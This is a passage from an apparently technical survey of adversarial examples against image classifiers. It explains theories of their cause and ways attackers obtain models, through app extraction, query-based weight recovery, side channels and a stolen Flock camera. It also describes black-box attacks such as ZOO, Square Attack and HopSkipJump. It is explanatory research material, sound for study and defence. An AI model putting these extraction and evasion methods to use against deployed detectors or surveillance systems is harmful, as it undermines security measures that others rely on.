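3. They computed a small change that made the network give the target label.
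4. They stored the altered photograph under the target label. To a person, the result was a dog that somebody had wrongly labelled "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The new network got 63.3% right when the targets were random and 43.7% when they followed the fixed rule. Guessing would give 10%. The second figure is more striking because, under the fixed rule, a network that learned from what people can see would call dogs "cat" and get nearly every normal photograph wrong. The 43.7% must therefore come from something in the calculated changes. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

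The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies later in 2019. Gabriel Goh suspected that some visible evidence for the target label had leaked into the pictures with random targets, and he measured how much. According to Ilyas and colleagues, this leak accounts for a small amount of the accuracy, and the fixed-rule version is designed so that relying on visible features leads to wrong answers. Goh also showed that the formal definition includes features that merely combine a robust, useful part with a fragile, useless one. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this point, but replied that a network trained on such features would have failed their test.

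Preetum Nakkiran's reply did more to limit the claim. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others of the same design trained from different random starts. A new network trained on these examples learned almost nothing useful. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4% with ordinary adversarial examples, but 11.3% and 7.8% with Nakkiran's kind. So some adversarial examples exploit flaws peculiar to one set of weights, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs. Ilyas and colleagues had not ruled these out.

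The share of each kind depends on the budget. Crawford and colleagues attacked one network and measured how far the change moved the combined output of four others trained in the same way. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful examples barely moved it, which marks them as bugs. At 8/255, the usual budget for these photographs, only 0.2% did. Bugs are also easier to undo. When the researchers applied the random crops, flips and colour shifts used in training to examples built not to carry over to other networks, about 86% returned to the correct label, while about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one.

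The theory has had more trouble with the reverse experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features. Ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network kept 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3/255, against 3.7% for a network trained on the original photographs. At 8/255 it kept 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took a gap of this kind as a sign that robust features alone don't make a robust network. Crawford and colleagues instead think their network had gone back to using fragile features, because the same pictures can be sorted in more than one way. If they are right, cleaning the data isn't enough to remove fragile features.

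### Geometry that puts errors close to everything

Other researchers have tried to prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) began this work by studying data spread evenly over spheres in many dimensions. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of a sphere in $n$ dimensions wrong, and the errors form a single round cap, the arrangement that keeps them furthest from other points. The average point is then about $2.3/\sqrt{n}$ of the radius from the nearest error. That is 4.2% of the radius for $n = 3{,}072$ and 0.6% for $n = 150{,}528$, while two random points are typically 141% of the radius apart.

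Shafahi and colleagues (2018) dropped the need for any errors at the start. They place pictures in a cube with every pixel between 0 and 1, and assume that the classifier gives the class in question less than half of the cube's volume. A picture of that class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance $\epsilon$, with probability at least

$$1 - U \, \frac{e^{-\pi \epsilon^2}}{2 \pi \epsilon}$$

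Here $U$ is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. If the class fills the cube evenly, $U$ is 1, and $\epsilon = 1$ gives a probability above 99%. In a 224-by-224 photograph, $\epsilon = 1$ is a typical change of about two-thirds of a level per pixel.

The guarantee therefore depends on $U$, and real photographs are far from evenly spread through the cube, where most points look like static. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the space image classes occupy, using photographs of seeds and food and a set of AI-generated images. For seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average class fitted in a box of volume about $e^{-0.80 \times 3072}$. That makes $U$ a number of more than a thousand digits, so the formula guarantees only that the probability is above a huge negative number, which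 is true of any probability. The classes occupied even less of the space at higher resolutions. These volumes may be too low, because they were estimated from some 30,000 altered copies of a few hundred originals per class, and copies probably fill less space than new photographs would. But the error would have to be enormous for the theorem to give a useful bound.

Concentration in a tiny volume is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, but not sufficient. The classes must also lie far enough apart, and nobody knows how to check this for real photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore attacked networks at several resolutions. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on seeds, the change needed to fool it on 90% of pictures fell from a typical 4.0 levels per pixel at 64 by 64 to 1.7 at 400 by 400. The total L2 length rose from about 1.7 to 4.6, since the larger picture has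 39 times as many numbers to alter. So more pixels seem to help the attacker even where the theorems fail. The researchers leave open whether the data or the network design is responsible.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the geometry of the region of pictures that a network assigns to a label, rather than the geometry of the data. They started from random static, followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen label at least 90% probability, and measured how many dimensions the resulting pictures spread over. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, they spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions. Natural photographs of one category spread over about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. A region that fills nearly every dimension passes close to any picture, so a small change can move the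 picture into it. On CLIP, the region for a string of nonsense letters was about as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension, averaging about 250 in the most robust. In those networks, a few of the smallest regions yielded recognisable horses, dogs and deer instead of static. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a fragile network the search barely has to move from the static where it starts, so the end points keep the static's dimensions. High dimension may therefore partly be another measure of fragility, and Salvatore and colleagues didn't test whether training a network to have smaller regions makes it more robust.

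### What people see

The theorems cover any classifier, including a person sorting photographs. If adversarial examples were inevitable for natural pictures, people would have them too, yet people still see a panda after a change that makes a network label it a gibbon. Either natural pictures don't satisfy the theorems' assumptions, as the volume estimates suggest, or people have weaknesses that nobody has found. The second possibility is hard to exclude because no one can compute a gradient through a human brain, so researchers can only compute changes on networks and try them on people.

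*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed et al., 2018) found that changes computed to fool networks can also mislead people who see a picture only briefly. The changes were designed to fool ten networks at once, each with an added stage that imitated how the human eye blurs things away from the centre of gaze. Volunteers saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a masking image, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". They made more errors on the altered pictures than on controls with the same changes flipped upside down. When a picture showed neither option, people chose the label the changes were computed for more often. The changes were visible, but they didn't mislead people who had time to look.

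Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). Volunteers compared two altered versions of one photograph, one pushed towards "cat" and the other towards another label, and said which looked more like a cat. They chose the cat version more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. The effect is much weaker than in networks, where the answer itself changes. A forced choice can reveal a slight leaning in people who would still call the picture a vase.

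In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023), Gaziv and colleagues found larger effects by computing small changes on adversarially trained networks. These changes often altered what people reported seeing and could steer them to a chosen category, whereas changes of the same size computed on ordinary networks hardly affected people's answers. Human vision is evidently affected by small calculated changes, but it seems to be sensitive to different ones than ordinary networks are. This fits the fragile-feature account better than a theorem that treats all classifiers alike.

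### Features that share directions

The most recent explanation comes from research into how networks store information. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles, but it can represent 100 features if it lets their directions overlap. This is called superposition. It works because most features are absent from any one picture. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the layer's reading of feature $j$ is

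$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Small changes to many features can add up through interference, the combined effect of their slight overlaps with another feature. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading for "cat". Such combinations of features are rare in natural pictures, but an attacker can search for them.

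*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that very small artificial networks became more vulnerable as superposition packed more features into each dimension, but it was cautious about extending this to real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions. In toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition increased vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. However, vulnerability dipped when features were arranged in opposite pairs, so the amount of overlap isn't the only factor.

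Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly in ResNet-18, which classifies real photographs. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a layer's activity into individual features. The autoencoders worked better on robust versions of the network, as expected if features overlap less in those versions. PGD pictures activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean pictures did. FGSM pictures activated only 1.02 times as many, which the theory does not easily explain because FGSM also fools undefended networks. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness.

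Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer by making image classifiers pass their results through a narrow layer before choosing a label. They measured how an attack shifted the scores of labels that were neither its source nor its target, then compared those shifts with the ones predicted from the overlaps. With 2 dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten labels, the correlation was 0.89. With 10 dimensions it was 0.16, and in a lightly regularised network without the added layer it was 0.14. The theory's predictions were therefore much weaker in the networks most like ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them.

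### Why different models share weaknesses

Adversarial examples often fool networks they were not computed on, which only some of the explanations predict. If every network has errors near every picture, there is still no reason to expect two networks to err in the same place. The geometric theorems and the sample-size result therefore don't predict shared errors by themselves, and the adversarial-bugs explanation predicts that errors won't be shared.

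If networks trained on the same pictures all come to resemble the same linear classifier, linearity predicts that they will make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with digits altered to fool a maxout network. When a simple linear classifier also got a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%.

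If fragile features cause adversarial examples, different networks should make the same errors, because the features belong to the data and any network trained on it can learn them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures. Superposition may also help explain why attacks carry over between networks. Stevinson and colleagues found in toy networks that when features occurred independently, each network arranged them differently and only 5% of attacks carried over. Strong correlations between features made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks carried over.

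These tests are small by current standards. The relabelling results come from CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet, the sample-size theorem applies to artificial clouds of points, and the volume estimates come from pictures no larger than 96 by 96 pixels. Testing superposition directly would require reducing it in a large, ordinarily trained classifier without changing anything else, and no one yet has a method for doing that.

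## How does an attacker get hold of the model?

Gradient attacks need a copy of the classifier. Attackers can sometimes download one, or take it from a device or a phone app. They can also reconstruct it from the classifier's answers or from physical traces of the chip that runs it. Few of these routes give an attacker everything in the top row of the attacker table in the first section, but several give enough to calculate gradients.

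### Weights that are already public

Most developers who need an image classifier download a network that someone else has trained on a huge collection of photographs, replace its last layer with one for their own labels, and train the result on their own pictures. The part they keep is called an encoder, because it turns each picture into a list of numbers that the last layer uses to choose a label. ResNet-50 and CLIP are common choices, and developers who need an object detector often start from the YOLO family. Anyone can download the weights of all these models.

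The public part can be nearly the whole classifier. ResNet-50's encoder has about 23.5 million weights and produces 2,048 numbers per picture. A new last layer for ten labels therefore adds 2,048 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 20,490 numbers. If the developer trains that layer alone, more than 99.9% of the finished classifier is public. Many developers also fine-tune the encoder, letting training adjust its weights, and then the public copy only approximates the one in use.

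*Robustness of On-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) compared the models inside hundreds of Android apps and found that many resembled one another, and that developers widely fine-tuned networks from the internet. An attacker still has to know which network a product started from. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) showed that a classifier's answers can reveal this, and an attacker who knows the encoder can do a good deal without access to the last layer.

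### Captured devices

A device that analyses pictures on the spot has to store the software to do so, so an attacker may be able to get the software by taking the device. Flock Safety sells cameras that photograph passing vehicles for police forces across the United States. Cox (2026) reported in *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software* that a group calling itself stegan0gram had taken one down from above a road and copied nearly all of its storage. 404 Media and WIRED analysed the files together.

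The hackers couldn't read everything they copied, because the camera encrypted some of its storage. Constantin (2026) explains in *Why just destroy them* that they found several unencrypted partitions (separate areas of storage), one of which held a key that unlocked another area with much of the camera's video and still images. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called this "pretty bad security engineering". But much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted.

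TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that the clips lasted a second or two each. The hackers also recovered logs covering about 21 days, during which the camera took roughly 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles.

The software matters more than the footage to someone who wants to fool a Flock camera. Micah Lee (2026), in *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, examined the files after a transparency group published them, found 20 apps made by Flock, and could turn a library shared by 19 of them back into readable code. According to Cox, the software on the camera detects people, vehicles, licence plates and bicycles. The recovered material also shows mistakes the software made when no one was trying to fool it. It sometimes picked out bumper stickers, and once an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's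 saddlebag.

It is less clear whether the files include usable weights. Arntz (2026), in *Flock cameras are tracking people as well as cars*, writes that they "reportedly contained software models that detect people". This description is second-hand and doesn't establish that anyone has the detector's weights in working form.

Even a complete detector would be only part of Flock's system. The camera selects, crops and uploads useful frames, and Flock's servers appear to read the plates, according to TechSpot. An attacker with the detector's weights could calculate how to make the camera miss a car, but making the system misread a plate would mean attacking a model that was never on the camera. The hackers did not break into the servers. Lee found login credentials for the servers in plain text but did not try them, because connecting without Flock's permission is illegal.

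Some of the weaknesses were already known. In 2025 the security researcher Jon Gaines took apart a Flock reader and documented flaws that could give an intruder full control. Flock acknowledged the flaws and said that exploiting them required physical access. A public vulnerability record, GCVE (2025), lists Flock plate readers with firmware up to version 2.2 as storing code unencrypted. The camera Lee examined had a software build from June 2025, but its Android security updates stopped in June 2018. Flock responded in 2026 that it had received no report through its disclosure process and lacked the detail to assess the hackers' claims.

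Work of this kind used to take a specialist, but that is changing. In October 2026 Schneier described a car owner who had the AI model Claude analyse a cheap replacement dashboard unit and found unwanted software on it. Schneier was struck that an ordinary person had managed this.

Military equipment has a similar problem, since an attack drone ends its flight in enemy territory. The New York Times reported that a Russian Molniya drone that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 carried unencrypted code, which Ukrainian examiners could read. Such code can show which model a device loads and how it preprocesses the camera's pictures. An attacker needs those details, because a change calculated for the wrong preprocessing may not survive the device's actual preprocessing. The weights usually sit in a separate file from the code, so an examiner can have one without the other.

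Sometimes an attacker can get the model without having the device. In *aill be watching you*, researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, downloaded the on-device AI files for two types of Wyze home camera from the manufacturer, using product names and firmware versions that anyone can look up. They then had to reverse engineer the libraries that run the models, and the two cameras used different libraries.

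### Models inside phone apps

Apps that check a face or scan a bank card often run their classifier on the phone, which saves time and keeps the picture private. Every user then receives the same weights. An attacker can install the app on their own phone and study it for as long as they like.

Xu, Liu and colleagues collected 16,500 popular Android apps for *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2019) and found that 211 used deep learning. Developers had encrypted only 19.2% of the models and obscured 39.2%, for example by replacing the names of layers with meaningless ones. Meaningless names make a model harder for a person to understand but don't change its gradients.

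*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021), the larger survey, covered 46,753 apps from American and Chinese app stores. Of these, 1,468 used machine learning, and 41% of those stored their models in the app package with no protection. A phone has to decrypt a protected model before running it, so the researchers ran protected apps and looked for the decrypted model in memory. They recovered models from 66% of the protected apps they ran, using methods they call unsophisticated. If that rate held for every protected app, an attacker could get a model from about 80% of the 1,468.

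Many of the recovered models did security work, recognising faces, reading identity cards, or checking that a live person rather than a photograph was in front of the camera. The survey is five years old, and developers may have become more careful since. Models are still hard to protect, because they have to run on a phone that the attacker controls. Hardware that decrypts and runs a model in a sealed part of the processor would make copying harder.

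### Copying a model through its answers

A company that runs its classifier on a server can keep the weights private, but users still see the classifier's answers. Copying a model from its answers is called model extraction. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes several goals for it. A thief who wants to avoid the cost of training needs a copy that is about as accurate as the original. Someone planning an attack would rather have a copy that also makes the original's mistakes. The most demanding goal is a copy that gives the same output as the original on every possible input.

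For very simple models, an exact copy takes only school algebra. Take a classifier with two labels that computes $w \cdot x + b$ and turns it into a probability $p$ (a logistic regression). Undoing the last step gives

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model that takes $d$ pixel values has $d + 1$ unknowns, including the bias, so $d + 1$ suitable queries are enough to find them all. That means 5 queries for a picture of four pixels and 3,073 for a small colour photograph.

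In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models from commercial services by querying them. Copying a classifier of handwritten digits on Amazon's service took 650 queries, the same as the number of unknowns (64 weights and a bias for each of ten labels).

Neural networks have no such simple equations, so Tramèr and colleagues instead trained copies on the target models' answers and got small networks that agreed with the targets on nearly every input. A copy like this imitates the target but has its own weights, and its gradients are only similar. It therefore serves as a surrogate model, and the attacker has to hope that images made to fool it transfer to the target.

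An attacker can sometimes copy a model cheaply. In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz sent ordinary photographs to a commercial image-analysis service, trained a network on the answers, and got a reasonable copy for about $30.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov went after the weights themselves in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). Their method exploits the bends described in the second section, where a hidden unit switches on and the gradient jumps. The two-pixel example from that section shows why the jump gives the unit away:

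$$\text{lead}(a, b) = 0.85 - a - 0.2\,b + 0.5 \max(0, \; a + b - 0.6)$$

With the last term off, the slopes for $a$ and $b$ are −1 and −0.2. With it on, they are −0.5 and +0.3. Both slopes rise by 0.5, so the hidden unit weighs the two pixels equally. An attacker who can only send inputs and read scores can measure the slopes on either side of a bend, and the change between them gives the hidden unit's weights up to a scale factor. Repeating this for every unit recovers the first layer, and the attacker can then work through the next one.

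The researchers copied a digit classifier with 100,000 weights in under an hour, using about 3 million ($2^{21.5}$) queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. A network with 4,000 weights took about 370,000 queries. At an assumed price of a dollar per thousand queries, copying the larger network would cost about $3,000.

The conditions are much stricter than those for imitation. The attacker has to know the architecture, be able to send any numbers as input, and see the scores to many decimal places. The network has to be a plain stack of fully connected layers with the max(0, ·) function between them. Deeper networks were harder still because the method sometimes had to guess on which side of its bend each unit was active, and each additional unit doubles the number of combinations.

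Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) later removed some of these limits in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* by avoiding the guessing. They tested their method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights, where the older approach would have had to search $2^{256}$ combinations. The step that replaced this search took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

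In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2025) then recovered nearly a million weights from a CIFAR-10 network that returned only a label rather than scores. So hiding the scores makes exact recovery more laborious but does not by itself prevent it.

These networks are still small and simple compared with ResNet-50, which has some 25 million weights and uses kinds of layers that the demonstrations left out. The best-known result of this type against a large commercial model is partial. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI language models for under $20. An attacker also can't run the exact attacks through a roadside camera, because they can't see the network's scores or set its exact input values through a lens.

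### Side channels, theft and leaks

A chip's power use, electromagnetic radiation and computing time all vary with the numbers it is processing. These are called side channels, and cryptographers have used them since the 1990s to recover secret keys. An attacker can try the same on a network's weights, which are also numbers that a chip multiplies repeatedly.

*CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) used a probe held near the chip to recover small networks from two kinds of microcontroller, including the number of layers, the number of units in each, the activation functions and the weights. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) extended weight recovery to Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers that developers build into robots and cameras.

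Other studies recover only the architecture, not the weights. In *TPUXtract* (2024), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues identified the settings of each layer with 99.91% accuracy for models running on a Google chip for edge devices. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas showed in *Cache Telepathy* (2020) that a program sharing a processor with the target can narrow down the design from patterns of memory use. For VGG-16, an older photograph classifier, they reduced more than 5.4 trillion candidate designs to 16. The shorter list helps an attacker build a good surrogate, and the attack works in a shared data centre without physical access to the machine.

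An attacker can also steal the model from the people who made it, or get hold of it after they lose it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to get a model's weights, from bribing staff to exploiting flaws in the computers that store them. The report is about the largest AI models, but most of the methods would work on a classifier too.

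Known leaks vary in how much they expose. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. In 2020, according to TechCrunch, a misconfigured server let anyone register and read the source code of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. An attacker can learn about preprocessing and defences from source code, so it can be useful to someone who already has the weights.

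### How the routes compare

| Route | Cost to the attacker | Knowledge gained | Would the owner notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | A download | Everything if the product uses the model unchanged, otherwise most of it or an approximation | No |
| Captured device | One device and skilled work | Whatever the owner left readable, but nothing that runs on a server | A missing device, yes, but perhaps not the copying |
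| Phone app | A download, plus some analysis if the model is encrypted | Usually the weights and architecture | No |
| Imitation by queries | About $30 in one study | A surrogate with similar answers | Possibly, from the query records |
| Exact recovery by queries | Hundreds of thousands of queries or more | All the weights, for small and plain networks | Probably, if anyone watches the volume |
| Side channels | Laboratory equipment and a device, or a place on the same processor | Often the architecture, sometimes the weights | Unlikely |
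| Theft or leak | From nothing to a spying operation | Potentially the training data and defences as well | Often only once the model is public |

Owners have the best chance of noticing query attacks, because every query passes through their server. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019) built a detector called PRADA that raises an alarm when a customer's queries are spread in an unnatural way. It caught all the extraction attacks published before it, with no false alarms. Attacks that send ordinary photographs, as *Knockoff Nets* did, look more like normal use, and an attacker can also divide the queries among many accounts.

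If an attacker steals a camera to get the model, its owner may mistake the theft for vandalism, since people across the United States have been tearing down Flock cameras in protest. The attacker can avoid alerting the owner at all by buying the same product in a shop.

Public weights and phone apps are the easiest sources and give the most complete copy of the model, with no break-in and no contact with the owner's servers. Exact recovery by queries is the most technically impressive route, but a practical attacker would probably try it last. Whatever the route, the copy no longer matches the model exactly once the owner retrains the classifier, though image changes computed on the old version may still fool the new one.

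## How much can an attacker do with only part of that knowledge?

Many attackers don't have the target's exact weights. They may have only a model that imitates it, the target's public encoder, or a way to send it images. Researchers measure how much the missing knowledge matters by attacking the same target with and without its weights.

### The same target with and without its weights

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020), Carlini and Farid attacked a classifier that tells computer-generated pictures from photographs. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random photograph. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Using the detector's weights, they lowered its AUC from 0.95 to 0.0005 by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, so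 it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. They then trained their own detector and attacked that instead, without using the original's weights. The pictures from this second attack still lowered the original detector's AUC to 0.22.

Some detectors have no private weights. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) studied three that rely on an autoencoder, the part of an image generator that compresses a picture into a code and rebuilds it. An autoencoder tends to rebuild its own generator's pictures more accurately than photographs, so these detectors flag any picture with a small rebuilding error. An attacker can often download the same autoencoder and follow the gradient that increases the error. On 300 generated pictures and 100 photographs, changes of 3 or 4 levels out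 of 255 were generally enough to bring the AUC to 0.5 or below.

Demchenko and colleagues also tested an attacker who guessed wrong about which autoencoder the detector used. The attack still worked, though it was strongest when the guess was right.

### Attacking a stand-in

Carlini and Farid's second attack relied on transfer. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model, computes adversarial examples on it with the usual gradient methods, and sends them to the target. This can work because different networks learn some of the same fragile features.

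In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed that the surrogate can even be a different type of model from the target, such as a logistic regression standing in for a neural network. They also attacked handwritten-digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They sent each one 800 queries, trained a surrogate on the answers, and computed adversarial examples on the surrogate. These examples fooled the Amazon classifier 96% of the time and the Google one 89%.

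The surrogate's gradient can be quite inaccurate and still help an attacker. In the second section's example of a linear classifier, a change with only 60% of its signs right still had nearly 80 times the effect of random noise.

Attacking several surrogates at once makes transfer more likely. Write the gradient of surrogate $i$ as a part $\mu$ that all the models share plus a part $\xi_i$ peculiar to that one. The average over $K$ surrogates is

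$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i = \mu + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \xi_i$$

If the peculiar parts are unrelated and about equally large, averaging over $K$ surrogates shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ and leaves the shared part $\mu$ unchanged. Four surrogates therefore double the relative weight of $\mu$, the part an unseen target is more likely to respond to. The gain is smaller when the surrogates resemble each other, because their peculiar parts overlap and don't cancel.

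Attacks transfer less well between models that are less alike. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between ten public encoders in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. On their scale, an attack computed on one version of CLIP scored 0.55 against a closely related model and 0.09 against the large version of DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions.

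Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, argue that most transfer experiments make the attack too easy by giving attacker and defender the same training pictures. They built classifiers to tell bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each pair they collected one set of pictures through Google and another through Bing. The attacker's model may or may not match the defender's in the source of its pictures, its architecture, and the share of training pictures in each class, which makes eight cases.

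In about 13,000 tests, a mismatch in data source, architecture or class balance noticeably reduced the attacks' success. Attacks on the rarer class seemed easier than attacks on the more common one. A real attacker usually can't tell which of the eight cases applies, so they can't predict how much less effective an attack will be. But Alecci and colleagues also found that simple alterations to the image, which need no surrogate, were often effective. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies four of the eight cases to deepfake detectors, also because attackers rarely have the defender's data.

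### Asking the target

An attacker who can send pictures to the target and see its scores can measure the gradient instead of borrowing one. The simplest way is to change one pixel value at a time. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, give the formula that an attack called ZOO uses for pixel value $j$:

$$\hat{g}_j = \frac{\text{loss}(x + h\,e_j) - \text{loss}(x)}{h}$$

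Here $h$ is a small step and $e_j$ is a list with a 1 in position $j$ and 0 everywhere else. The attacker needs one query for the original picture and one more for each pixel value. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 150,529 queries. An attacker who has the weights can compute the same gradient with one forward and one backward pass.

Measuring one gradient would take almost 42 hours at one query per second. It would cost about $150 at a dollar per thousand queries, the price assumed in the previous section's example of model copying. A ten-step PGD attack needs ten gradients, or about 1.5 million queries, for a single photograph.

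Later attacks save queries by accepting a rough gradient. Instead of changing one value, the attacker changes all of them at once in a random direction $u$ and measures the slope along it:

$$\frac{\text{loss}(x + h\,u) - \text{loss}(x)}{h} \approx u \cdot \nabla_x \text{loss}$$

The attacker repeats this for many directions, multiplies each direction by its slope, and adds up the results. For the linear classifier above, 1,000 random directions would give the right sign for about 53% of the pixel values. The resulting change would move the score by about 3. This is a fifteenth of the maximum possible with these weights, but it is 25 times the effect of random noise and takes less than 1% of the queries that a full gradient needs. Getting 60% of the signs right would take roughly 9,000 queries, so a surrogate that gets that many right saves thousands of queries at every step.

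The Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes a random square of the picture by the full budget, queries the target for its scores, and keeps the change only if the loss has gone up. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who introduced it in 2019, needed fewer than 200 queries on average against standard ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13 levels out of 255). The thousandfold reduction in queries is partly due to an easier goal. The attack only has to find one change that works, and a great many changes work against undefended classifiers.

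HopSkipJump works even if the target returns only a label. It starts from a picture that already gets a wrong label, however different from the original, and then changes it to look more like the original.

1. Search along the line between the two pictures for the point where the label flips. Halving the interval ten times finds it to within a thousandth of the line's length.
2. Make many small random changes at that point and record which of them give the wrong label.
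3. Add up the changes that gave the wrong label and subtract those that gave the right one. The result points roughly away from the boundary, into the region of wrong answers.
4. Take a step in that direction, then return to step 1.

Each answer here is a single yes or no, so the attacker learns less from it than from a list of scores.

If one query attack fails, another may still succeed. Rajhans and Khawarev worked with security data rather than images, but one of their results applies to any classifier whose score has flat stretches. They attacked a model that spots phishing sites from 48 features of the web address. The model adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so its score jumps at certain values and is flat in between. ZOO therefore mostly measured slopes of zero. It used 980 queries per example at each budget and left the model's average accuracy across the budgets tested at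 98%. The Square Attack reduced it to 36% with 150 queries.

### Knowing the encoder but not the last layers

A classifier built on a public encoder can be written as $F(E(x))$, where $E$ is the encoder and $F$ is the private layers on top. The attacker can't calculate the gradient of the classifier's loss, because that requires knowing $F$. But $F$ receives only the encoder's output, so if an attacker could alter a picture until its encoder output was identical to that of a cat photograph, any $F$ would give both pictures the same label. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can instead try to move the encoder's output far from its original value.

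AdvEncoder is an attack of the second kind. It needs neither the private layers nor the data used to train them. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested it with a budget of 10/255 on eleven encoders, each trained on CIFAR-10 by a different method. They also tested their own defence, ZePAD. The table gives the average accuracy over the eleven encoders.

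| Task of the finished classifier | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, AdvEncoder | ZePAD, no attack | ZePAD, AdvEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93.3% | 22.4% | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| STL10 photographs | 82.6% | 52.0% | 82.5% | 73.1% |
| Road signs | 79.2% | 17.2% | 94.5% | 74.9% |
| House numbers | 66.4% | 13.1% | 94.6% | 87.0% |

On average, keeping the last layers private gave little protection on three of the four tasks, but results varied widely between encoders. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack ranged from 10% to 47%, depending on how the encoder had been trained.

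ZePAD uses three encoders. Two are public ones, trained by different methods and then tuned on adversarial examples. The defender trains the third privately on clean pictures. Each encoder has its own last layers. A formula weights their answers by confidence, so an answer with 90% confidence counts six times as much as one with 50%. The private encoder tends to be more confident on clean pictures, and the other two on altered ones.

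Much of this protection seems to come from the attacker's ignorance, based on one of the researchers' comparisons. On a set of animal photographs, a classifier built on one public encoder got 35.5% right under attack. Adding the other encoders without adversarial tuning raised this to 59.4%, and the full defence reached 74.7%. About 60% of the improvement thus came from parts that the attacker had not used in the calculation, but could include after obtaining them.

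### Closed vision-language models

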